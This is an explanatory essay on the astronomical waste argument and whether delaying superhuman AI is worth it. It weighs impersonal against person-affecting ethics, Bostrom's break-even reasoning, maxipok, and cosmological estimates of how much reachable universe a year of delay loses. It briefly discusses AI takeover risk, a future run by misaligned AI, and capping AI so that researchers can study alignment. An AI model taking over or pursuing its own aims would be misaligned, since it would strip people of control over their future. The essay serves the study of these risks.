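# Astronomical waste and the impersonal cost of delaying superhuman AI

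## Background: impersonal value, existential risk and delay

Anyone able to build superhuman AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, has to decide when to build it. Waiting allows more safety work, which lowers the risk that people lose control of the AI, but it also delays whatever good the technology brings. How long it is worth waiting depends on how much risk the delay removes, and on whether the losses that count are those of people alive now or those of everyone who might ever live.

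In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a civilisation that is slow to use the resources of space forgoes an enormous number of possible lives, but that this loss is tiny compared with the loss from never using them. Applied to AI, the argument implies that years of delay are worth accepting if they even slightly lower the chance of losing the future.

AI companies now face this choice in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks, to January, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. He wanted more time for security and for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants a greater slowdown. In *One of AI’s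 most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast as they can, and thinks they should probably slow down now. The philosophical argument concerns delays of years and decades, which are much longer than six weeks.

### Superhuman AI, caps and catastrophes

Superhuman AI would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, as decisively as a chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster. Companies and journalists mostly call it superintelligence. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a November 2026 news report from Common Dreams, defines that word similarly but adds that the system improves itself. Self-improvement is more a prediction about how such AI would arise than part of what it is.

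A cap is a deliberate, temporary limit that holds AI at roughly human level while researchers study alignment. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a looser limit, which would restrict how far AI may surpass people and rise as confidence in safety measures grows. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

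Any such limit must allow for AI's uneven abilities. Business Standard reports that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 has designed quantum circuits that in some cases improve on published ones by an order of magnitude or more. "Roughly human level" therefore has to mean something like human level overall, with some skills already far above that.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cuts its potential. Permanence matters because no later effort can undo the loss. A plague that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A takeover by AI with its own aims might be one even if many people survived.

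Expected value is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A £200,000 house with a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of £200, so £200 is roughly a fair price for a year's insurance. The argument about delay applies the same calculation to the future. If a catastrophe would destroy all of the future's value, cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of the value the future would otherwise have.

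### Impersonal and person-affecting views

On an impersonal view, the value of possible future lives counts, whoever ends up living them, as well as the interests of people who already exist. Suppose a woman will be taking a medicine for two more months, and any child she conceives during that time will have a lasting ailment but still a life worth living. If she waits, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting benefits no particular child, since the healthy one would not otherwise have existed. Most people still make the impersonal judgement that it is better for her to wait.

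The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same point about public policy. In *The Further Future* (1983), he imagined a community choosing between two energy policies that are both safe for two centuries. The riskier one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time, then leads to a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Because the choice of policy affects who is later born, the victims would never have existed under the safer policy, so it is hard to say that the riskier one made them worse off. Parfit later held, in a talk, that such effects are just as bad "even though they would be worse for no one". He called this the No-Difference view, and admitted that fewer people agreed with it than he had hoped.

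On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here mainly those now alive. If a couple with two children decide against a third, who might have been very happy, most people would say they have done nothing bad, because the decision is worse for nobody. Jan Narveson's slogan for this is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, according to *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025), extinction makes things neither better nor worse, other things equal, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Other things would not be equal if extinction killed eight billion people, since that would be terrible for all of them. Milder person-affecting views give possible people some weight, but less than people who will exist whatever we do.

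Calculations of astronomical waste are usually based on the total view, the impersonal view that ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being across all lives. A village of 1,000 people with ten units of well-being each has a total of 10,000. A village of 2,000 people with six units each has a total of 12,000, so on the total view it is the better outcome, although each person in it has less.

The total view leads to a conclusion most people do not want to accept. As Philip Kitcher (2000) puts it in *Parfit's Puzzle*, if value is the aggregate of whatever makes life worth living, then ten billion people with excellent lives make a worse world than some vastly larger number whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He also showed that one can reach it without starting from the total view. He starts with a population of people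 who are very well off and adds an equal number who are worse off but have lives worth living and affect nobody else. Someone may well call that an improvement. Next, the worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses, until all are equal. That also looks like an improvement, but there are now twice as many people, all with a lower quality of life than the original group. If these steps are repeated often enough, the best outcome is an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Parfit regarded this as an unsolved problem and did not accept the conclusion.

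This bears on delay indirectly, because a future spread across many galaxies might contain excellent lives as well as many of them. But anyone who decides whether to delay by the number of lives alone is relying on the kind of addition that causes the problem.

### Why the two views disagree about delay

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out in an analysis that takes the person-affecting side and leaves the impersonal one for later work. That is some 62 million people a year. If superhuman AI would bring cures for disease and ageing, then many of those who die during a delay would have lived had it come earlier, and on a person-affecting view their deaths are the main cost of waiting. (This does not make haste automatically right. A launch that goes wrong could kill the same people, and everyone else.)

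On an impersonal view, deaths from waiting count too. But a ten-year delay still leaves nearly all the lives that an earlier start would have allowed, while losing the future eliminates them all. Because so many possible lives are at stake, a small improvement in the odds of avoiding that loss can outweigh even a very large number of deaths from waiting.

Appealing to the interests of people not yet born mostly cannot reconcile the two sides, and Parfit's energy case shows why. A ten-year delay to superhuman AI would change people's careers, moves and marriages, and therefore which children they have. After a few generations, almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the delay, and the delay would be neither better nor worse for them. In a footnote to his 2003 paper, Bostrom makes the general point that our present actions would typically not affect any future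 person's level of well-being. A strict person-affecting view therefore counts only the people alive now and a few special cases, such as children already conceived.

### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

Writers use the phrase "astronomical waste" for two different losses. Bostrom coined it for the lives that never happen because stars burn unused while a civilisation prepares to expand. Many later authors use it for the loss when a civilisation never expands. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives as one example Carl Shulman's remark about the astronomical waste "if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact". The entry suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for this second meaning.

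Delaying expansion into space loses only a small fraction of the value that an existential catastrophe would destroy. The EA Forum entry roughly estimates that a decade of delay wastes perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth of that value in expectation, which is a million times as much. The billionth is a guess based on the age of the universe, about ten billion years, and better cosmology may change it. Because the gap is so large, using one phrase for both losses can turn an argument for caution into an argument for speed. From here on, "astronomical waste" means only the loss from delay, and "the loss of the future" means the loss from never expanding.

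### Earlier versions of the argument

Parfit argued in 1984 that the worst thing about extinction is the future it prevents. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he said, believe that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed that the difference between killing 99% and killing 100% is very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if the survivors can recover, nearly all of history is still to come. He expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who would mourn the lost happiness, and also from people who care little for sums of happiness but a great deal for science, art and progress towards a just world. Rendall, in a paper on the badness of extinction, quotes an estimate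 that the war that kills everyone would be something like a million times worse. The astronomer Milan Ćirković extended the concern from losing the future to merely postponing it. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, he calculated, in work dating from 2002, that each century of delay in colonising our local supercluster forgoes about $5 \times 10^{46}$ potential human lifetimes.

Parfit's remark about what most people believe was a guess, and psychologists have since tested it. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, explains the guess by saying that people will focus on the individuals who suffer and die, and so will find the deaths of the first 99% worse than those of the last 1%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States using a slightly altered version of Parfit's three outcomes. Their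 respondents thought that human extinction needs to be prevented, but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think, but the survey is weak evidence about whether they are right to think it, since more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers changed what they asked them to consider.

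### The quantities that decide the question

Seven quantities do most of the work in what follows.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | risk of the transition | the probability that the transition to superhuman AI loses the future |
| Δp | fall in that risk | how much lower p becomes because of a delay |
| δ | yearly delay loss | the fraction of the future's value lost for each year that expansion starts later |
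| h | background risk | the yearly probability, while waiting, of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superhuman AI |
| q | permanence risk | the probability that a cap meant to be temporary is never lifted |
| u | takeover value | the value of a future run by misaligned AI, as a fraction of the value of a good human-guided future |
| r | safety progress | the yearly proportional rate at which further work lowers p |

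Since r is a proportional rate, the same r lowers the risk by fewer percentage points when the risk is already low. If p is 20% and r is 10% a year, a year of work brings p down to 18%, so Δp is 2 percentage points. If p is 2%, a year of work at the same rate lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points.

Published estimates of the danger from AI are not quite estimates of p. Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams. Christiano's even odds are for an AI takeover, and assume that people build AI as fast as they can. The value lost in a takeover depends on u. If the AI created a future nearly as good as the one humans would have made, u would be close to one and there would be little point in waiting to prevent a takeover. If that future were worthless, u would be zero and all the future's value would be lost.

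The costs of waiting are δ, h and q, and q is probably the hardest to quantify. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026), argues that heavy investment drives current progress, that investment depends on momentum, and that a pause would probably end the momentum and make a restart difficult. If that is right, q is high. The post argues from how markets behave and does not estimate the probability. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate existential risk. OpenAI took nearly the opposite position on the same day. According to NDTV Profit, the company thinks that if superintelligence would cost people control of their own future, it would be better to go without it for good.

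## Bostrom's 2003 argument, premise by premise

Bostrom first estimates how many potential lives are lost with each century of delay. He then argues that this reasoning favours safety, although it seems at first to make an overwhelming case for speeding up technology.

### Counting the lives

Ćirković had already made an estimate of this kind, but it assumes that a civilisation could use everything that now goes to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he counted stars and asked how many minds each could power.

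The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, contains roughly $10^{13}$ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might use each star to power a planet-sized computer that performs $10^{42}$ operations per second. (Bostrom took that number from an unpublished manuscript.) A human brain performs about $10^{17}$ operations per second or fewer, and he thinks that simulating enough of a person's surroundings to make life seem ordinary would not add much. The number of minds the supercluster could run at once is then

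$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}.$$

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about $10^{38}$ lives, or about $3.2 \times 10^{28}$ lives per second, since a century has about $3.16 \times 10^9$ seconds. Bostrom rounds this up to "about" $10^{29}$, then writes "more than" $10^{29}$ in the next part of the paper. His figures don't support "more than" unless lives last only about thirty years.

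Some people doubt that a simulated person would be a person, so Bostrom also gives a biological version. He supposes that an average star could support $10^{10}$ people, slightly more than live on Earth now. The supercluster could then hold $10^{23}$ people at a time, and each second of delay would lose about $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ lives, so his wording here, "over ten trillion", is correct.

The two versions differ by a factor of $10^{15}$. Both leave out most of the universe's resources, because the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilisation will have settled parts of it first. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

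### First speed, then safety

The apparent case for speed has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The stars within reach could support an enormous number of people, biological or simulated.
2. Those people would have lives worth living.
3. A good life adds as much value when many other people exist as when few do.
4. A good life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
5. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses them, so a civilisation that expands later supports fewer lives in total.
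6. Therefore each second of delay loses an enormous amount of value, and speeding up technology seems to do more good than almost anything else.

Bostrom calls the premise about lives worth living a weak one, meaning that it assumes little. Most people think that typical lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide lives at least that good. But it might not do so, and the premise is therefore probably less safe than he suggests.

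Bostrom also thinks the argument applies to non-utilitarians. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness should still mind the waste if those goods add up across people and keep their value over time. They need only add up partially. If diversity is one part of what makes a world good, a larger population may contribute less and less to it, but the other parts can still grow with the number of people.

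The reversal keeps all of these premises and adds three:

7. A civilisation might never expand, because an existential catastrophe could happen first.
8. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades.
9. People should choose whatever has the greatest expected value.
10. Therefore even a very small change in the probability of expanding matters more than a change in the date.

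Bostrom concludes that utilitarians can simplify "maximise expected aggregate utility" to "minimise existential risk". He says cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

That argument supports safety, which does not always require delay. It supports postponing superhuman AI only with the further premise that waiting lowers the risk.

### The break-even rule

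Bostrom does not show how he gets 10 million years, but a simple model reproduces it. Suppose the future lasts $L$ years if it goes well, and each year is worth the same amount $v$. If people build superhuman AI now, they lose the future with probability $p$, so the expected value is $(1-p)Lv$. If they wait $T$ years, the risk falls by $\Delta p$ but only $L-T$ years remain, so the expected value is $(1-p+\Delta p)(L-T)v$. Waiting is better when

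$$(1-p+\Delta p)(L-T)v > (1-p)Lv.$$

The $v$ cancels. Rearranging what remains gives

$$\frac{\Delta p}{1-p+\Delta p} > \frac{T}{L}.$$

The right-hand side is the fraction of the future that the delay uses up. The left-hand side is the fall in risk divided by the probability of success after the delay. That probability is included because a delay loses good years only if there is no catastrophe.

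Take $L$ to be a billion years. The table gives the longest delay worth accepting for a one-point fall in risk.

| Risk without the delay | Risk with the delay | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 10 million years |
| 20% | 19% | 12 million years |
| 50% | 49% | 20 million years |
| 90% | 89% | 91 million years |

Bostrom's "over 10 million years" is therefore right for any starting risk above 1%, and the delays in the table grow in proportion to the length of the future. A one-point reduction in risk is worth a longer delay when the starting risk is higher.

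For a ten-year delay, $T/L$ is $10^{-8}$. A 20% risk would have to fall by about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, or slightly less than a millionth of a percentage point, to justify the delay. (The EA Forum entry's figure of a billionth is based on ten billion years instead.) Bostrom therefore exaggerates a little when he writes that "even the slightest effect" on the probability outweighs the effect on timing, although the threshold is far lower than any change in risk that anyone could measure.

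The rule also applies to speeding up expansion. One second is about $3 \times 10^{-17}$ of a billion years. Starting expansion a second sooner creates something like $10^{28}$ lives on the computer estimate, but the expected loss is still greater than the gain if doing so raises the risk by more than about $3 \times 10^{-17}$.

In this model, the loss per year of delay, δ, is $1/L$, or one billionth. Cosmology gives a better value for δ, but for short delays the rule stays the same except that $\delta T$ replaces $T/L$.

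### Which premises matter most

The exact number of lives makes no difference to the break-even rule, because $v$ cancels. Someone who accepts only the biological estimate should wait as long as someone who also accepts the computer estimate. The number only has to be large enough for the future to outweigh what people alive today lose by waiting.

The other premises matter more. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, lists four ethical questions on which the priority of existential risk depends:

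- Is it important that people exist in the future?
- If so, does each further period in which humanity flourishes add less value than the one before?
- Should we discount future benefits?
- Should we maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes?

He answers yes, no, no and yes.

Adding up value across lives allows the future as a whole to outweigh nearly everything else. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* supports a similar premise by an analogy with conservation work, and concludes that the importance of shaping the long-term future grows roughly in proportion to the expected number of people in it. But the narrower comparison between delay and catastrophe doesn't require full aggregation. Suppose the second half of a billion-year future adds only half as much value as the first. A year's delay then loses less than a billionth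 of the total value, because it removes a year from the end, where extra years add least, while a catastrophe still destroys all of it. Diminishing value therefore weakens the case for putting the far future ahead of today's problems, but makes delay a smaller loss compared with losing the future.

Time discounting increases the share of the future's value lost to delay. Bostrom says that his argument can accommodate some discounting, but this is true only if the rate is very low or falls towards zero. At a constant 1% a year, a ten-year delay loses nearly a tenth of the future's value, compared with a hundred-millionth without discounting.

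The model also assumes that the future ends at a fixed date, when the stars burn out, so waiting shortens it. If a civilisation instead lasted a billion years from whenever it began to expand, waiting would lose nothing. If the future is likely to be short, a decade is a larger part of it and the threshold rises.

The premise that delay lowers the risk is probably the most open to challenge. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives no evidence for it, since the paper is not about AI in particular. His point about very small effects on risk also applies if waiting raises the risk. If the background risk h is 0.01% a year, ten years of waiting adds a risk of about 0.1%, far more than the $10^{-8}$ lost to astronomical waste. A small probability that a temporary cap becomes permanent could add a much larger expected loss. On the impersonal view, then, these risks are likely to be a much stronger reason against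 waiting than the unused starlight.

### Maxipok

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom turned his conclusion into a rule for anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humanity, utilitarian or not. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The 2013 paper also gives new figures, the most cautious of which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom says an existential catastrophe would lose more than $10^{16}$ lives, even without space settlement or simulated minds. The $10^{16}$ figure assumes a billion people alive at any time for a billion years, each living a century. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save $10^8$ (100 million) lives in expectation.

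Another calculation uses $10^{52}$ future lives and gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves $10^{50}$ expected lives. Bostrom then says that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-20}$, is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or $10^{20}$. The product is actually $10^{30}$, as a reader pointed out in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a question on the EA Forum, so Bostrom understated the value by a factor of ten billion. The conclusion would be the same with either number, so the correction doesn't answer people who doubt the inputs.

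These calculations compare a fall in risk with lives saved today, so the number of future lives no longer cancels, and overestimating it distorts the comparison. In a podcast interview, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad discusses two mistakes that he thinks inflate such estimates: confusing cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, with the risk in a particular period, and ignoring background risk. Suppose that the risk is 1% in every century. Humanity can then expect to last only about a hundred centuries, so a billion people at a time would add up to about $10^{11}$ lives. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save about 1,000 lives in expectation, not 100 million. A ten-year delay would lose about a thousandth of the future's value, which is still small but 100,000 times the share lost in the billion-year model.

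### Objections to the rule

Other critics accept that the far future matters most but think there are important ways to affect it besides avoiding catastrophe. Beckstead thinks the astronomical waste argument shows that consequences for the distant future are overwhelmingly important compared with short-term ones, so people should judge actions by how they change the whole course of civilisation's development. Preventing a catastrophe would change that course, but improving institutions or values might too.

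MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, develop this into a direct argument against maxipok. They imagine that small terrorist groups can make bioweapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok recommends the world government. To show why they think this is wrong, they split the effect of an action into two parts:

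$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript $x$ stands for the action and $b$ for a baseline of achieving nothing. The first term is the value of changing the risk, and the second is the value of making a surviving future better or worse. If a good future without the world government is worth 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government has a net value of −0.04.

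The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion, because it works for any loss that is a fixed fraction of the future's value. Here the left-hand side is 1% and the loss is 5%. With a billion-year future, a cap on AI whose side effects made everything afterwards 1% worse, perhaps because it needed a surveillance system that nobody could later dismantle, would lose as much value as a ten-million-year delay. But a delay could also improve the future. MacAskill and Assadi cite limits on computing power as one way to gain time for deliberation before irreversible decisions.

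Maxipok would still be a good rule if possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

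They consider two other ways to defend the assumption. The first is that value has a fairly low upper limit, so most surviving civilisations come close to it. But they find it very implausible that badness has a similar limit, and without one, bad futures could vary enormously in value. The second is that the best uses of resources are so much better than ordinary ones that any future without them is nearly worthless. They are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups may divide space between them. If some groups use their share in the best way and others don't, the value of the whole could fall anywhere between nearly nothing and the maximum.

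One could also defend the focus on catastrophe by claiming that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi think this would support a different rule: maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. That rule would give little reason to work on alignment, because a misaligned AI that killed everyone might carry on such a civilisation. They also doubt the claim that these effects fade. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against stored originals, and they think some permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

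Several people defended maxipok in comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the EA Forum. One objected that Bostrom had offered maxipok "at best" as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can't be false. It should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with the alternatives, and the paper doesn't directly show that another rule would do better. The same commenter suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most ways of locking in a flawed future leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. Those would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already tell people to avoid them. This is a reasonable defence of the rule in ordinary cases, but not in the case of the world government, where the loss is only 5%.

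*Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a position between the two sides. It treats avoiding catastrophe as necessary but not sufficient, and adds the aim of reaching a state where people, or whoever is in charge, keep reflecting well on what to do and correcting their mistakes. It largely accepts that good reflection would lead to similar results wherever it happened, and that waste from delay is small in relative terms. But it advises against committing to any particular version of good reflection now, since nobody yet knows what it requires.

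Another commenter on the EA Forum summary gave a more practical argument for maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. If so, governments could probably negotiate a cap on AI more easily as protection against a shared catastrophe than as a step towards any particular future.

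## How much of the reachable universe a year of delay loses

In the billion-year model, δ, the yearly delay loss, was one billionth. Cosmology gives a better estimate. While a civilisation waits, distant galaxies move permanently out of its reach and stars burn fuel that it could have used.

### Why galaxies move out of reach

Space is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving apart. Gravity will hold the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies in its small cluster, the Local Group, but everything outside that group is receding. The expansion is speeding up, and cosmologists call whatever drives it dark energy. In their standard model, the density of dark energy never changes, and large distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

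A spacecraft on its way to another galaxy therefore has to cross a gap that grows during the journey. Its progress is easiest to follow on a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. Once distances double at regular intervals, light covers half as much of this map in each interval as in the one before. If it covers 8 billion light years in one interval, it covers 4 billion in the next, then 2 billion, and so on, so the total never passes 16 billion. Nothing that leaves now can reach a galaxy further away than that.

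The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the actual limit at 16.5 billion light years. He calls the region within it the affectable universe, which is everything that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could ever reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Light leaving now can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, because the expanding space behind a light ray also carries the ray away from us.

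### The yearly loss

A signal sent next year will miss a year of travel, so the radius $R$ of the affectable universe shrinks by one light year per year on the map of present distances. The volume of a sphere is proportional to $R^3$, so a small change in radius changes the volume by three times as large a fraction:

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta R}{R} = \frac{3}{16.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}.$$

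That is one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's "one part in 5 billion" is the same result, rounded. He also rounds the number of galaxies, which he calculates as about 17.5 billion. One part in 5.5 billion of that is 3.2 galaxies, which agrees with his statement that about three galaxies leave the affectable universe each year. (This is an average, since galaxies in a cluster leave together.)

If every reachable galaxy is worth the same, δ is therefore about $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ per year. This is less than a fifth of δ in the billion-year model and nearly twice the EA Forum entry's guess of a billionth per decade.

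In his book *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the loss should be judged relative to humanity's whole potential, although losing three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, sounds like a reason to hurry. The break-even rule likewise depends only on the relative loss. By Ord's figures, it would take about 50 million years to lose 1% of the affectable universe and a billion years to lose about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left.

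### How much depends on speed

Nobody knows how to travel at close to the speed of light. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far self-replicating probes could get at three speeds below that of light, assuming that each probe would coast between galaxies and use a rocket to slow down at the end.

| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Greatest distance | Bright galaxies within reach |
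|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

Even Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes reach far fewer galaxies than Ord's 20 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and estimate that the observable universe has about 170 billion of them, while Ord counts 400 billion galaxies of all kinds. Their probes also lose speed as space expands, so one launched at half the speed of light gets only about half as far as it would if its engines kept it at that speed.

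The launch would take very little time or energy on their assumptions. Automated machines would dismantle Mercury in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm would capture a third of the Sun's output, and fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would convert at least half of the energy they received into the probes' motion. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself from an asteroid. To allow for collisions with dust, the civilisation would send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. The most energy-intensive option, fusion, would need six hours of the Sun's output. If the replicating machine weighed 500 tonnes instead, the launches would need about 900 to 11,000 years of sunlight.

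Armstrong and Sandberg offer this to show that known physics allows such a project. They do not predict that anyone will carry it out this way. δ depends on whether the arrival of superhuman AI determines the launch date. If superhuman AI could design and run the whole project, a ten-year cap would delay the launch by about ten years. If the launch would have to wait for something else anyway, the cap would delay it by less.

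Speed greatly affects how many galaxies a ship can reach but has almost no effect on δ. A ship that travels at a constant fraction $F$ of light speed can reach a sphere of radius $F \times 16.5$ billion light years, and each year of delay takes $F$ light years off that radius, so $F$ cancels out of the proportional loss. Ord finds nearly the same proportional losses at any speed between 2% and 100% of light speed. Below about 2%, the result depends on how galaxies are arranged near the Milky Way, and below 0.2% a ship might never escape the Milky Way.

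Reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so a delay spent developing better engines can make up for the volume it loses. An increase in speed of one part in 16.5 billion offsets a year's delay. Going from 80% to 99% of light speed multiplies the number of reachable galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's table by 5.4, which would offset a delay of nearly ten billion years. This is a weak argument for capping AI, though, because superhuman AI would presumably develop better engines sooner than people would.

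### Fuel that stars burn

Stars also use up energy while a civilisation waits, and Ćirković estimated this loss. He took the light output of the local supercluster, at least $10^{12}$ times that of the Sun, and assumed that all of it ends up as waste heat at the temperature of space, 2.73 degrees above absolute zero. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature, so he could convert the wasted light into lost computation, about $5 \times 10^{70}$ bits per century. He supposed that a civilisation could use a tenth of this, and divided that by $10^{23}$ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's figure for the complexity of one human being, to get $5 \times 10^{46}$ lives per century.

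That last step is loose. Bostrom assumes that a human brain performs $10^{17}$ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, each of Ćirković's "lifetimes" would allow $10^{23}$ operations and last about 12 days. His total is therefore a poor guide to the number of lives, but this doesn't affect δ, which depends only on the share of usable energy that a year of starlight takes away.

The share lost depends on what a civilisation can use as fuel. A star like the Sun radiates about 0.068% of its mass over a life of ten billion years (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*). If starlight is the only usable energy, a year of waiting wastes about $10^{-10}$ of the supply. The share is smaller for small red dwarfs, which burn for trillions of years, and larger for stars near the end of their lives. Adding this to the loss of galaxies brings δ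 to about $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$.

An advanced civilisation could probably get far more energy from stars than by collecting their light. Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, more than 80 times what a star radiates in its lifetime. A year of starlight would then be about $1.2 \times 10^{-12}$ of the energy available from the stars. If a civilisation could convert all of a star's mass into energy, the share would fall to $6.8 \times 10^{-14}$. Either way, the lost fuel is negligible next to the lost galaxies. Nobody knows whether such engineering would work on this scale, but if it doesn't, the fuel loss would raise δ by only about half.

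### Would a colder universe be worth waiting for?

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković also argue that a civilisation might do better to leave its energy unused for a very long time. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb its heat. The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the background radiation left over from the early universe, which cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor near $10^{-30}$ degrees above absolute zero, and the same energy could then erase up to $10^{30}$ times as many bits as today. On this reasoning, the mass of the Earth could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could if it were all used now. The three researchers call this strategy aestivation, after the summer equivalent of hibernation, and suggest that it may explain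 why we see no alien civilisations.

If they are right, a civilisation has no reason to start using its energy early, but it still has a reason to collect matter early, because galaxies keep moving out of reach. The effect on δ depends on whether value requires contact between a civilisation's parts. If isolated galaxies can add value on their own, δ remains $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$. If everything valuable has to happen inside one connected civilisation, distant galaxies add little, because they would have to send back their results while the universe was still warm. The loss from a year of delay would then be at most $6.8 \times 10^{-14}$, the fraction of stellar mass that turns into light each year. It might be zero, because a civilisation that planned to wait a trillion years might leave its stars burning anyway.

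In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that the argument gets the thermodynamics wrong. A computer erases errors by using up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. A computer needs to send its disorder into the background radiation only if it has nowhere else to put it, and today's universe has many other places.

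In their example, heat flowing from a hotter body to a colder one can drive an engine that clears a computer's memory and moves the disorder into the colder body. The engine works until the temperatures are equal, and the number of bits it can clear doesn't depend on how cold space is. Waiting would benefit a civilisation only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up all the order in it. Until then, the cooling of space is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

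The reply seems convincing about the present universe, which is nowhere near equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues checked with Sandberg that they had summarised the original argument fairly. They admit their model is crude and leaves out much of what happens to radiation in an expanding universe. They don't estimate how much usable order disappears each year, so their paper gives no new number for δ. But it does mean nobody should reduce δ on the assumption that the best time for computing is still far off.

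### Rival civilisations

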